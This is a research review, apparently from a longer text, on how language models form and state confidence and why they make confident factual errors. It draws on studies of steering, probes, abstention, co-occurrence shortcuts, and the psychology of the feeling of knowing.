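If the stated number is a real self-assessment, something inside the model should assess the answer. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues looked for this in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model a trivia question with its own earlier answer, followed by a request to rate its confidence. The model might compute its confidence from the question and answer only when it reaches the request. Or it might assess the answer while writing it, store the result, and retrieve it when it reaches the request. A transformer can't use later text when processing earlier text, so anything stored right after the answer can't be a response to the later request.

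They found evidence for storage at the line break directly after the answer:

- Steering means adding a vector to the activations during a run. They took the average difference between high-confidence and low-confidence cases and added it at the line break, which moved the stated confidence up or down, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of the network. At the final token of the prompt, where the rating comes out, the same kind of change worked best later, in layers 30 to 35. At the token next to the line break it did nothing.
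- They copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a run on a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, though the question and answer in the prompt were unchanged. Copying between two high-confidence questions caused only a general disturbance.
- They stopped the final token from attending to the line break. With a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, this changed the digit in about 21% of cases, compared with about 10% when they blocked an unrelated token. Blocking the question and answer themselves had no more effect than that control.

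The blocking result did not appear with the longer main prompt, perhaps because the information travels through the many tokens in between. Most of the other effects were partial, so the line break is probably one of several routes. The general pattern also held on mathematics and exam questions, in Qwen 2.5 7B, and in the reasoning model Magistral Small 24B, though disrupting the line break alone had little effect in Magistral.

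The stored signal contains information beyond token probability. Six measures of token probability together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Steering at the token just before the answer, where the model predicts the answer's first word, did not change the stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question.

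That conclusion supports the claim that the model assesses its own answer, but not yet that it assesses whether the answer is correct. Even with the extra information, stated confidence was a worse guide than token probability (AUROC 0.71 against 0.75). None of the interventions changed whether the answer was right. They changed a signal that already correlated with stated confidence, so they would have worked equally well if that signal measured plausibility, and a wrong answer can be plausible, as "Chicago" is for Obama's birthplace.

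The companion study on abstention tested whether models use their confidence. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 four-option questions and got 63.7% right. When it could also decline, it declined 56.6% of them, and its accuracy on the rest rose to 69.1%. The token probability from its first answers was a far better predictor of which questions it would decline than their difficulty or topic. Steering Gemma 3 27B from the low-confidence extreme to the high-confidence extreme cut its abstention rate from 66.5% to 7.0%.

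The steering result is good evidence that something like confidence controls abstention, but it isn't direct evidence about stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues built the steering vector from token probabilities, contrasting cases where the model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining with cases where the preference was weak, so the vector may partly encode a preference for answering as well as confidence. Stated confidence did independently predict abstention in all the models tested, even though it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. That combination is odd if stated confidence is simply an estimate of correctness, and it is the starting point for Kumaran's later paper on commitment.

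### Confidence as plausibility

One can test whether a model's confidence follows correctness or plausibility by giving it an answer to rate. Kim and Kang put an answer where the model's guess would go and let the model write only the probability. The answer was either the correct one or a wrong one that another model had given to the same question. On average, the correct answer received 0.056 more confidence than the wrong one. It received the same confidence in 46% of pairs and less in 22%. Wrong answers of an unsuitable kind, taken from other questions, received an average confidence of only 0.183, so the models' confidence depended much more on whether an answer was plausible than on whether it was correct.

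These figures imply an approximate AUROC of 0.55, if the correct answer gets more confidence in the remaining 32% of pairs and ties count as half. For their own answers to different questions, the same models had an average AUROC of about 0.70. The comparison is rough because the supplied answers are not the models' own. Across different questions, confidence that only roughly tracks difficulty is enough to raise the AUROC. Difficulty can't separate two answers to the same question, which would explain why most of the discrimination disappears in that comparison.

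One weakness of this test is that a model that never learned where someone was born has no basis for rating the right city above a plausible wrong one, so an honest estimate would be similar for both. The average of 0.056 mixes such questions with ones the model could answer. However, a model that does not know the facts should have low confidence in both answers, and these models were generally overconfident. The results also cover only short answers from fairly small models. When the models answered wrongly, they gave their own answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct answer.

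In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the network that produce high confidence in wrong answers. They studied Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, mainly on factual questions, and had each model answer and then rate its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, they made a second version of the conversation in which the model appeared to have given the correct one. They then measured how strongly the model favoured high ratings over low ones in each version, and selected the cases where substituting the correct answer sharply reduced that preference.

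Zhao and colleagues traced the preference for high numbers to a small part of the network, which they call a confidence mover circuit. They used an attribution method, which estimates how much each internal connection contributes to a difference in output. The 3,000 highest-scoring connections, out of more than 500,000, reproduced at least about 70% of the effect on their own, and removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference. Most of the important components were in the middle and late layers. The same components recurred across question sets, and Qwen2.5-7B had a similar arrangement.

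In a control experiment to test what this circuit responds to, researchers replaced Qwen2.5-3B's wrong answers with four kinds of substitute and measured the change in the preference for high numbers. In one case, the model had answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, but the correct answer was "politician".

| Substitute for the model's wrong answer | Example | Average change |
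|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

Replacing the model's answer lowered confidence by about the same amount whether the substitute was true, false or absurd. Zhao and colleagues infer that the circuit produces confidence in whatever answer the model has given, largely regardless of whether that answer is correct.

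The study's selection of cases limits this conclusion. It included only cases in which the correct answer received much less confidence than the model's wrong one, so the models were bound to look insensitive to the truth. In another group, which the study excluded, inserting the correct answer raised confidence. None of the ten most important components in that group were among the ten most important in the first. The circuit therefore explains one kind of confident error, but not how the models handle cases in which the correct answer does affect confidence.

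Weakening the circuit greatly lowered the ECE, for example from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama on PopQA. This is weaker evidence of better self-assessment than it looks. Platt scaling, an ordinary recalibration method, reached 0.008 on half of the same data, and Zhao and colleagues report no AUROC. The setting with the lowest ECE also had a Brier score of 0.161, while a somewhat gentler intervention had an ECE of 0.063 and a Brier score of 0.146. The answers were the same in both, so the better calibration probably came with a loss of resolution.

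### Confidence as readiness to commit

Kumaran's June 2026 study compares how well a model's stated confidence predicts whether its answer is correct and whether the model will commit to it. The model first answers a question and states its confidence, without being told about any later choice. It is then shown its answer again and chooses whether to commit to it by showing it to a user or to reply "I don't know". The study calculates a separate AUROC for each prediction, using the same questions.

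The score for keeping the answer was 0.16 higher on average across eight models, four question sets and several ways of asking. The two scores were nearly equal for token probability. The gap was about as large in reasoning models as in the others, and it remained when the instruction about abstaining changed from cautious to neutral.

Confidence can predict whether a model keeps an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct, even when the confidence is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model gives 50 questions 80% confidence and gets 40 right, and gives another 50 questions 40% confidence and gets 20 right. If it keeps every answer at 80% and withdraws every answer at 40%, its confidence predicts the decision with an AUROC of 1. The AUROC for correctness is only 0.71, because both groups contain right and wrong answers. The gap is 0.29, although the model's confidence depends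 only on its chance of being right.

Kumaran tried to remove from stated confidence whatever it shares with the evidence about correctness, using token probability as a stand-in for that evidence. The method fits a line that predicts stated confidence from token probability and keeps only what the line fails to predict. In the four models without reasoning, this remainder still predicted whether the model would keep its answer (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). Removing stated confidence from token probability in the same way left a remainder that predicted both correctness (0.69) and whether the model would keep its answer (0.63).

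So part of the stated number is related to the model's later decision but not to whether its answer is correct. Kumaran describes the number as a readout of how ready the model is to commit. But a mistaken estimate of correctness could produce the same pattern. If a model overestimates the chance that Chicago is right, and both its stated confidence and its later decision depend on that estimate, the error will raise the number and make the model keep the answer without making the answer correct. The error would remain after subtracting token probability, and it would predict the decision but not correctness. Kumaran accepts that a badly calibrated estimate can still count as confidence, so the disagreement is partly about what to call the number.

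The internal evidence has the same ambiguity. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the activations right after the answer predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, before the model had seen any mention of abstaining. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66. Just before the answer, the two scores were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of this information appears once the model has answered. The two probes used directions in the activations that were almost exactly at right angles, so moving along one direction hardly changes the other probe's reading.

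Kumaran also steered Gemma 4 along the part of the stated-confidence direction that it doesn't share with token probability. Pushing towards low confidence made the model withdraw more answers. Pushing the other way had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model withdrew only 15% of its answers to begin with. In Gemma 3 27B the two directions were too similar to separate, so this causal result comes from only one model. It shows that stated confidence and the decision to withdraw an answer share an internal cause, but that cause could be a readiness to commit or a mistaken belief in the answer.

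Token probability is also an imperfect proxy for evidence about correctness, most obviously in the reasoning models, where it had little relation to either outcome. The evidence that part of a model's confidence is unrelated to correctness is therefore stronger for the models without reasoning.

### Confidence as learned phrasing

A model could also have learned what confident replies look like without learning when to give them. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tried to trace stated confidence back to training texts in OLMo models and in versions of Llama whose later training data are public. For each question, they retrieved ten training texts that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for confidence and the number the model gave. They then estimated each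 text's influence from gradients, which describe how training on a text would change the network. A text counts as influential if training on it would change the network in a similar way to training on the model's own output.

Xia and colleagues divided the number of comparisons in which a subject text had more influence than a confidence text by the number in which it had less. The ratio was 0.78 for OLMo2-13B, meaning that subject texts had more influence in about 44% of comparisons. It was 1.42 (about 59%) for the smaller OLMo2-7B and 1.16 (about 54%) for the older OLMo-7B. Xia and colleagues suggest that OLMo2-13B may imitate expressions of certainty to some extent. Three models are too few to tell whether size explains the pattern, but the larger model was not better grounded in the subject.

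When the researchers left the stated number out of the calculation, the ratios barely changed (0.75, 1.41 and 1.17). They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could equally mean that the method mostly measures which texts resemble the question, the answer and the request, and does little to explain why the model chose 90% over 60%. Searching by shared words will also miss relevant texts with different wording, and twenty texts are a tiny sample of the training data.

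Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, searched the written reasoning of nine models for phrases associated with high or low confidence. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option after the reasoning, so the results are only indirect evidence about stated confidence. In a Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, "maybe" and "perhaps" were associated with higher confidence, while "double check" and "subtract" were associated with lower confidence. Some of these phrases probably reflect the type of question, since "subtract" appears in arithmetic and the data combined mathematics with reading comprehension.

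To test whether the phrases themselves change confidence, Ozaki and colleagues told each model to avoid the five that most raised it, and in a separate run told it to use them. Avoiding the phrases lowered the ECE in most models, but using them also lowered it in five of the nine, which is hard to explain if the phrases inflate confidence. The instructions also changed the answers. In the Llama version of R1, avoiding the phrases reduced the ECE from 0.245 to 0.079, but accuracy fell from 62.0% to 25.1%. Phi-4 mini is better evidence that the phrases inflate confidence, since its accuracy hardly changed and its AUROC rose from 0.509 to 0.711. The experiment shows that instructions about wording can disturb confidence, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the words.

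Training gives the clearest evidence that a model's stated confidence is partly a habit. Gemma 3 4B reported near-maximum confidence on almost everything, but Cacioli could predict from its activations whether its answers were correct, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.84 depending on the layer and token. (Probes have also beaten stated probabilities in forecasting.) Cacioli then sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions and fine-tuned the model to report a confidence based on how many were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

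The planned version of the experiment failed. It trained the model only on questions for which the most common answer was correct, to avoid teaching it false answers. As a result, nearly all the training examples had high confidence, and the AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. After seeing this failure, Cacioli included every question, and the AUROC rose to 0.774 on new questions. Training on the same confidence values in shuffled order gave an AUROC of 0.501, so learning the format alone did not explain the improvement. The model trained on every question was right on 77.1% of the answers it rated 95% and on 22.3% of those it rated 5%, and it rarely gave any other rating.

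The training signal needed an answer key because Cacioli counted how many answers were correct, not how many matched each other. A model that always gave the wrong answer "Chicago" would therefore have received a target of 5%. The fine-tuned model's accuracy also dropped by 7.5 points on these questions, and the successful version still needs replication. But it shows that a model's activations can hold useful information that the confidence it usually states leaves out, and that training can make its stated confidence reflect some of that information.

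### Which accounts are compatible

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies measured different things. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues describe when an assessment of the answer forms and where the model stores it. Kim and Kang's experiments with supplied answers show what affects the assessment, and the abstention experiments show what else depends on it. Cacioli's fine-tuning changes how the model turns the assessment into a number. All of these experiments are consistent with a model that assesses its answer just after writing it, based largely on how plausible the answer is. The model would then use that assessment both to rate the answer and to decide whether to keep it, and would express it in a range of numbers picked up in training.

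Stated confidence in Gemma 3 27B isn't just a copy of token probability, and the model doesn't compute it from scratch when asked for it. It is also more than a stock phrase, because changing the stored activations changes the number in a predictable direction. Gemma 3 4B before fine-tuning comes much closer to giving a stock phrase. The idea that the number is a faithful estimate of correctness has the least support. Plausible wrong answers get nearly as much confidence as right ones, and the part of the number that token probability doesn't explain has no consistent relation to being right. The evidence still allows a weaker version of this idea, in which the number estimates correctness but relies heavily on cues such as plausibility and familiar wording. Names that often occur together in training text could be another such cue.

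That weaker version is hard to distinguish from readiness to commit, because a model that overestimates its chance of being right should also be ready to commit. Announcing a large penalty for wrong answers before asking for the confidence number could separate the two. The penalty doesn't affect whether Obama was born in Chicago, so an estimate of correctness should not change, while readiness to commit should fall. Kumaran's design can't distinguish them because the models gave their confidence before they were told about any choice.

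## How learned associations produce confident errors

Some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. Nothing about Adam Kalai's name indicates his birthday, so a model that hasn't stored the date can only guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the date three times and got three different wrong answers. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect a model fresh from that training to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Asking again and comparing the answers can often catch guesses like these.

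Some facts follow a pattern that has exceptions. A surname, for example, often but not always matches a person's nationality. A model that has learned such a pattern can get an exception wrong, giving the same answer every time with high confidence. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual detection methods miss these errors, and that neither using larger models nor training models to say "I don't know" solves the problem.

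### An experiment with invented people

Real training text contains countless associations of unknown strength, so Wang and colleagues made up a population in which they could set the strength themselves:

1. They invented 20,000 people, each with a first name, a middle name, a surname and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city.
2. They linked surnames to attribute values. With probability ρ (rho), a person has the value linked to their surname. Otherwise the value is a random pick from all the possible ones.
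3. They wrote 50 short texts about each of the first 10,000 people and trained small GPT-2-style models on them. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about 5,000 of those people.
4. To test detection, they asked for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training texts and of strangers, whom they created by changing those people's middle names. A detector had to tell the answers about known people from the answers about strangers.

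The researchers tried five detectors. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model gave the tokens it wrote. Two entropy measures capture how widely it spread its probability over the possible next tokens. The other two were a score computed from attention patterns and a linear probe on the activations. Some detectors worked well at ρ = 0, but performance dropped as ρ rose, and at 0.9 most were of little use. The same happened when the researchers taught SmolLM2-1.7B, a model already trained on ordinary text, about the invented people.

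A little arithmetic shows why confidence stops being informative. If there are $K$ possible birth cities, the chance that a person comes from the city linked to their surname is

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}$$

With 200 cities, the surname alone justifies 0.5% confidence in a person's city at ρ = 0 and about 90% at ρ = 0.9. Without a correlation, a model can be justifiably confident only if it remembers the person, so high confidence is a sign of memory. As ρ rose, the models' answers about strangers matched the surname's linked value more often.

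The experiment counts every answer about a stranger as a hallucination. This is a somewhat odd use of the word, because the strangers have no true birthplace and the answers are neither right nor wrong. If the strangers had come from the same population as everyone else, 90% confidence in the city associated with their surname would have been calibrated at ρ = 0.9. The detectors fail to distinguish a remembered fact from an inference. This is almost exactly the distinction between situational and summary knowledge, and it gets harder to detect as the summary knowledge gets better.

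### Training the models to decline

Refusal training adds examples whose correct answer is "I don't know". Wang and colleagues wrote such examples about strangers, then tested the models on 5,000 known people and 5,000 new strangers with similar names. As ρ rose, the models answered fewer questions about known people correctly and declined fewer questions about strangers. This happened in all the models, which ranged from 100 million to 1 billion parameters, and the larger ones did no better.

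In more detailed tests on a mid-sized model, accuracy on known people fell because the model declined to answer, and almost never because it answered wrongly. So at high ρ it refused questions about people in its training data while answering questions about people who weren't in it. One possible reason is that when a surname predicts most answers, learning about each person separately improves the model's predictions less. Learning to decline questions about some attributes also didn't carry over to the others, which suggests that the model hadn't learned a general way to recognise unfamiliar people.

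### Co-occurrence in real models

For real models, no one can set ρ, so Wang and colleagues used Wikipedia to approximate it. They put SimpleQA's hard factual questions to GPT-5, DeepSeek V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. They asked each question ten times and took the most common answer. They then compared the Wikipedia articles that mention the things named in the question ($A$) with those that mention the things named in the answer ($B$):

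$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If the question's entity appears in 100 articles, the answer's entity appears in 60, and both appear in 40, then $J$ is 40/120, or about 0.33. The researchers sorted the questions into five buckets by this score.

The models' self-rated confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the agreement among their ten answers increased from the lowest-overlap bucket to the highest. The researchers also ran the five detectors from the synthetic experiment on the two smaller open models. The detectors got steadily worse at separating right answers from wrong ones as overlap rose, and in the top bucket most were barely better than chance.

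In one error, the model was asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. It answered the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), but the correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The phrase "computer scientist" has an overlap of 0.0785 with the ACM and 0.0099 with the Academy. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model relied on the general link between computer scientists and the ACM. Adve's name also overlaps more with the ACM (0.0006 against 0.0002), so the misleading association may be partly with her as well as with her profession.

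The overlap score measures how strong a link is, and a strong link isn't necessarily a spurious one. It uses the model's own answer, whether right or wrong, and true answers also tend to appear alongside their subjects. "France" and "Paris" would score highly. If accuracy rises with overlap, then higher confidence in the upper buckets is at least partly justified. There is some reason to expect this. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found that Gemini 3 Pro could directly recall 84.6% of the facts it had stored from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least-viewed fifth. (Page views are only a rough guide to how often two names appear together.)

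The decline in detection is harder to explain as justified confidence, because detection is measured by comparing right and wrong answers within the same bucket. The decline suggests that a strong association raises confidence in both, but it doesn't show that the association caused the wrong answers. A more direct test would measure, across all the errors, whether the question is more strongly linked to the model's answer than to the correct one, as in Adve's case. The causal evidence comes mainly from the invented people, where the researchers controlled the correlation.

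### Why generalising makes detection harder

Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument, which concerns a much simpler learner than a language model:

1. Each case is a point on a sphere, and its answer is +1 or −1. The learner outputs a number whose sign is its answer and whose size is its confidence.
2. In a correlated region, which covers a share ρ of the sphere, position nearly determines the answer. In one half of the region 99% of answers are +1, and in the other half 99% are −1. Position here plays the role of the surname. Everywhere else the answer is a coin flip, so the learner can only memorise it.
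3. The average answer in the correlated region has size 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, and elsewhere it is 0. A learner that generalises well must come close to these averages on new cases.
4. The detector flags an answer as a hallucination if its confidence falls below a fixed threshold. New cases in the correlated region get a confidence near 0.98, so with enough training data any threshold below 0.98 will miss them.

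They apply this to kernel regression, which predicts a new case from similar training cases. The table shows the confidence that each of three versions approaches as the training set grows.

| Learner | Correlated region, training cases | Correlated region, new cases | Elsewhere, training cases | Elsewhere, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooths over individual cases | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Pure memoriser | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
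| Memorises and generalises | 1 | 0.98 | 1 | 0 |

The pure memoriser is easy to check because it is confident only about cases it has seen, but it is useless on new ones, even where position would give the right answer 99% of the time. Kalai and colleagues similarly argue that a model which only repeated error-free training text would make no errors but would fail at the basic task of modelling the language. The learner in the last row is the closest to a modern language model, which stores many individual facts and also generalises. You can tell from its confidence when it is guessing outside the correlated region, but not inside it.

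As with the invented people, the "hallucinations" that escape the detector are right 99% of the time. The argument therefore shows that confidence can't separate memory from good inference. It also has a small gap, because the theorem covers only thresholds below 0.98. The last learner gives training cases a confidence of exactly 1 and new ones about 0.98, so a threshold of 0.99 could in principle separate them. In practice, noise could easily hide a difference of 0.02, and the difference would shrink further if the correlation were closer to perfect.

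The simplified model leaves out a lot. Kernel regression uses a fixed measure of similarity, whereas a language model learns which features matter. The extension to neural networks assumes very wide networks whose features hardly change during training, although Wang and colleagues also trained a small ordinary network and saw detection get worse in the same way. The learner can't abstain or reason before it answers. Its only confidence signal is its output, so the theorem doesn't apply to probes of internal activations.

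### When the prompt contains the deciding evidence

A learned association can mislead a model even when the prompt contains evidence against it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal account of how this can happen. In one example, the question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The car has to be there to be washed, but many models recommend walking, presumably because short distances and walking go together in the training text.

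In their account, a prompt activates competing paths, each consisting of a cue and what the model associates with it. Here the distance leads to walking, while the car wash leads to driving. By Bayes' rule, the odds between the two paths are

$$\frac{P(\text{shortcut} \mid \text{prompt})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{prompt})} = \frac{\text{training frequency of shortcut}}{\text{training frequency of correct path}} \times \frac{P(\text{prompt} \mid \text{shortcut})}{P(\text{prompt} \mid \text{correct})}$$

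If the shortcut is 100 times as frequent in training as the correct path, and the prompt favours the correct path by 20 to 1, the shortcut still leads by 5 to 1. If the prompt favoured the correct path by 200 to 1, the correct path would lead by 2 to 1.

Hu and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the prompt favours neither path, which makes the last factor 1. The model then takes the more frequent path, if that path leads to its answer at least as reliably as the other. The assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion, since it describes a model that ignores the evidence without explaining why. They also give a more general version, in which the evidence has a limited effect and a large enough difference in frequency outweighs it.

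The researchers tested the idea with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fitted both scientists, plus one fact that ruled one of them out. The model saw only the description and the two names. In separate questions, they checked whether the model knew the relevant fact about each scientist.

| Model | Error rate, less / more reasoning | Error rate when it knew both facts, less / more reasoning |
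|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% / 6.2% | 19.0% / 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% / 10.6% | 34.5% / 6.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% / 3.1% | 2.0% / 2.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% / 10.3% | 7.9% / 6.2% |

Gemini helped write the questions, so its low error rates may not be comparable with those of the other models. Having learned both facts reduced the models' errors but did not eliminate them. When the researchers put both scientists' full profiles in the prompt, six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning setting made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. This result is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the prompt does not affect the odds. Most failures occurred when the models had to both recall the facts and compare them.

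The better evidence that shortcuts override a prompt comes from 500 everyday choices like the car wash, where the prompt states the deciding constraint. Error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. Hu and colleagues did not have the training data and could not count how often each association occurred, so the frequency explanation is still a hypothesis.

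A general preference for famous names does not explain these errors. With more reasoning, GPT-5.2 chose the wrong scientist in 8.2% of cases when that scientist was the more famous of the two, and in 13.5% of the other cases. The researchers suggest that the misleading link is between a particular person and a particular attribute. Errors on the scientist questions were also hard to detect from the model's activations or outputs alone. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, detectors that used only these had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.66, while one that checked the answer against both profiles reached 0.99.

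### Removing the advantage of common words

If a language model gets some answers wrong because it favors frequent words, removing that bias should correct some of those errors. Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tried this in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, using factual questions from PopQA. A transformer scores each possible next token by comparing its final vector with a stored vector for that token. They found a direction in this space associated with how common a token is and removed it from the final vector.

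Llama-3.1-8B failed to rank the first token of the right answer highest on 358 of 500 questions. In 67% of these failures, the average final vector across all questions already favoured the wrong token the model chose. The scores from that average vector correlated with token frequency (0.57), which suggests that frequent tokens have some advantage regardless of the question. But removing the frequency direction restored the right first token in only 2.5% of failures, compared with 0.8% for a random change of the same size. Across eight models, removing it restored the right first token in 1.7% to 5.4% of failures.

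Two other edits help to explain this. Lowering or raising the chosen wrong token's support to the level typical of competitors in successful cases restored the right token in 7.3% of Llama's failures. Setting the right token's support to the level typical of successful answers restored it in 84.9%. The right answer was usually too weak to win, even against a competitor of ordinary strength. (The last edit requires knowing the right answer, so it isn't a practical correction. Even with it, the full answer was correct in only 38.0% of these cases.)

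The result counts against a general bias towards common words. It is weaker evidence against Hu and colleagues' account, which concerns how often particular things occur together. A model could prefer "Chicago" to "Honolulu" because of Chicago's link to Obama, and removing the advantage of common words would leave that link in place.

### Right answers that the model does not give

Ruscio and Thompson also looked for the right answer in the model's middle layers. They called the answer readable if its first token scored higher than up to eight alternatives of the same kind, such as other cities. In Llama-3.1-8B, the answer was readable in 30% to 43% of failures, depending on which of three decoding methods they used. A control probe trained on random labels gave 12.6%. All three methods agreed on only 13.4% of failures, so it is hard to establish that the answer was present in any particular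 case.

For 45 questions, Llama gave the right answer with one prompt format and failed with another. Copying activations from the successful run into the later layers of the failed one restored the right first token in 88.9% of cases, compared with 2.2% when the activations came from a different question. The model had evidently stored the facts but retrieved them only with some prompt formats.

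In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested how much better a model's activations identify right answers than its output probabilities do. They had three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answer about 1,700 questions 1,000 times each, then measured how often each scoring method ranked right answers above wrong ones. A probe trained on the activations did better than the best score based on output probabilities by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

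Some information that seems hidden inside a model can be read from its output scores. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. It answered "yes" every time, though half did not follow. A probe separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964, but the difference between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" reached 0.887. These scores were shifted towards "yes", and moving the threshold raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. In Qwen3-8B, the gap was smaller, with an AUROC of 0.989 for the probe and 0.980 for the output scores.

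A shifted threshold can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because they compared rankings, and shifting a threshold doesn't change rankings. Recalling a fact may also differ from judging an argument. Villuri and colleagues give another reason for caution. When models wrote their own conclusions, a classifier that used ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did.

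For larger models, the evidence comes from behaviour. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the text that originally preceded it, and as known if the model could answer four different questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26% to 34%. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counted as stored after one success but as not known after one failed question. Still, when models trained to reason did so before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall, and at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. The study did not measure confidence, so it does not show whether a model is any less sure when it fails to retrieve a fact and answers from an association instead.

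## Recognising a subject without knowing the answer

A model may recognise the subject of a question without being able to retrieve the answer, just as someone can know who Barack Obama is but not where he was born. Confidence based on recognition rests on summary knowledge of the subject. People and models do tend to know more about familiar subjects, but recognising a subject doesn't show that they know the answer to a particular question about it.

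Psychologists have studied this problem in people for decades as the "feeling of knowing", a person's judgement of whether they know an answer they haven't yet produced. Researchers also use the term to describe language models' behaviour, without claiming that models feel anything.

### How people judge whether they know an answer

One theory is that memory includes a monitor that can detect a stored answer even when the person can't retrieve it. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares this monitor to a computer's directory, which lists the files on a disk without opening them. In rival theories, there is no monitor, and people use cues to infer whether they know the answer. These cues can mislead them.

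A familiar question can make people feel that they know the answer. Reder and Ritter tested this in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?* (1992) with multiplication problems such as 23 × 27. Before answering each problem, people quickly judged whether they could recall the answer or would have to work it out. The experimenters separately varied how often people had seen whole problems and how often they had seen the parts. The quick judgements depended more on exposure to the parts than on knowledge of the answer. Schwartz and Metcalfe found a similar effect with pairs of words in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*. Seeing the first word beforehand made people feel more strongly that they knew the second, but didn't improve their recall of it. Generating the second word themselves, instead of reading it, improved recall but not the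 feeling of knowing.

Koriat's own theory, the accessibility model, is that the feeling of knowing depends on how much comes to mind, whether or not it is correct. In one experiment, 30 students saw strings of four letters for a second each. After a distracting task, they reported the letters they remembered and estimated their chance of recognising the string among eight options. The average estimate was 17.9% when they reported no letters and 87.6% when they reported four. When the number of correct letters was the same, students who reported more wrong letters generally gave higher estimates but recognised the string less often. The estimates were still useful because 88.8% of the reported letters were correct. On this theory, the feeling of knowing is usually accurate because most of what people remember is correct.

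In *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, Koriat (1995) tested what happens when memory misleads by giving 36 students 95 general knowledge questions, many of which tend to attract wrong answers. For example, 14 students tried to name the first Roman emperor, and none gave the right answer, Augustus. The students also estimated their chance of later picking the right answer from four options. Their estimates averaged 94.8% after a right answer, 84.2% after a wrong one and 59.1% after no answer. On the 37 questions that drew mostly wrong answers, the higher half of their estimates averaged 94.3%, but they then picked the right option only 30.5% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

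The two theories are compatible. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, propose that familiarity acts first, and that what comes to mind matters later, only if the question is familiar enough. In a language model, the rough counterparts of these cues are whether it recognises the names in the question and how readily it produces an answer.

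### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for an internal signal of recognition in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that were active at the last token of known names and inactive on unknown ones, or the reverse.

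The best features worked for all four kinds of subject. In the smaller model, the "unknown" feature was active on altered versions of famous titles, such as the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

The researchers also asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown subjects while changing the strength of these features. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline almost every question, and removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline far fewer. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it could make the model invent facts. For example, the unmodified model declined a question about Wilson Brown, a made-up basketball player, but answered it when the feature was strengthened. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

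The features also affect recall. In Gemma 2 2B, the attention heads that carry facts from the subject's name to the last position attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced these heads' attention even to known names.

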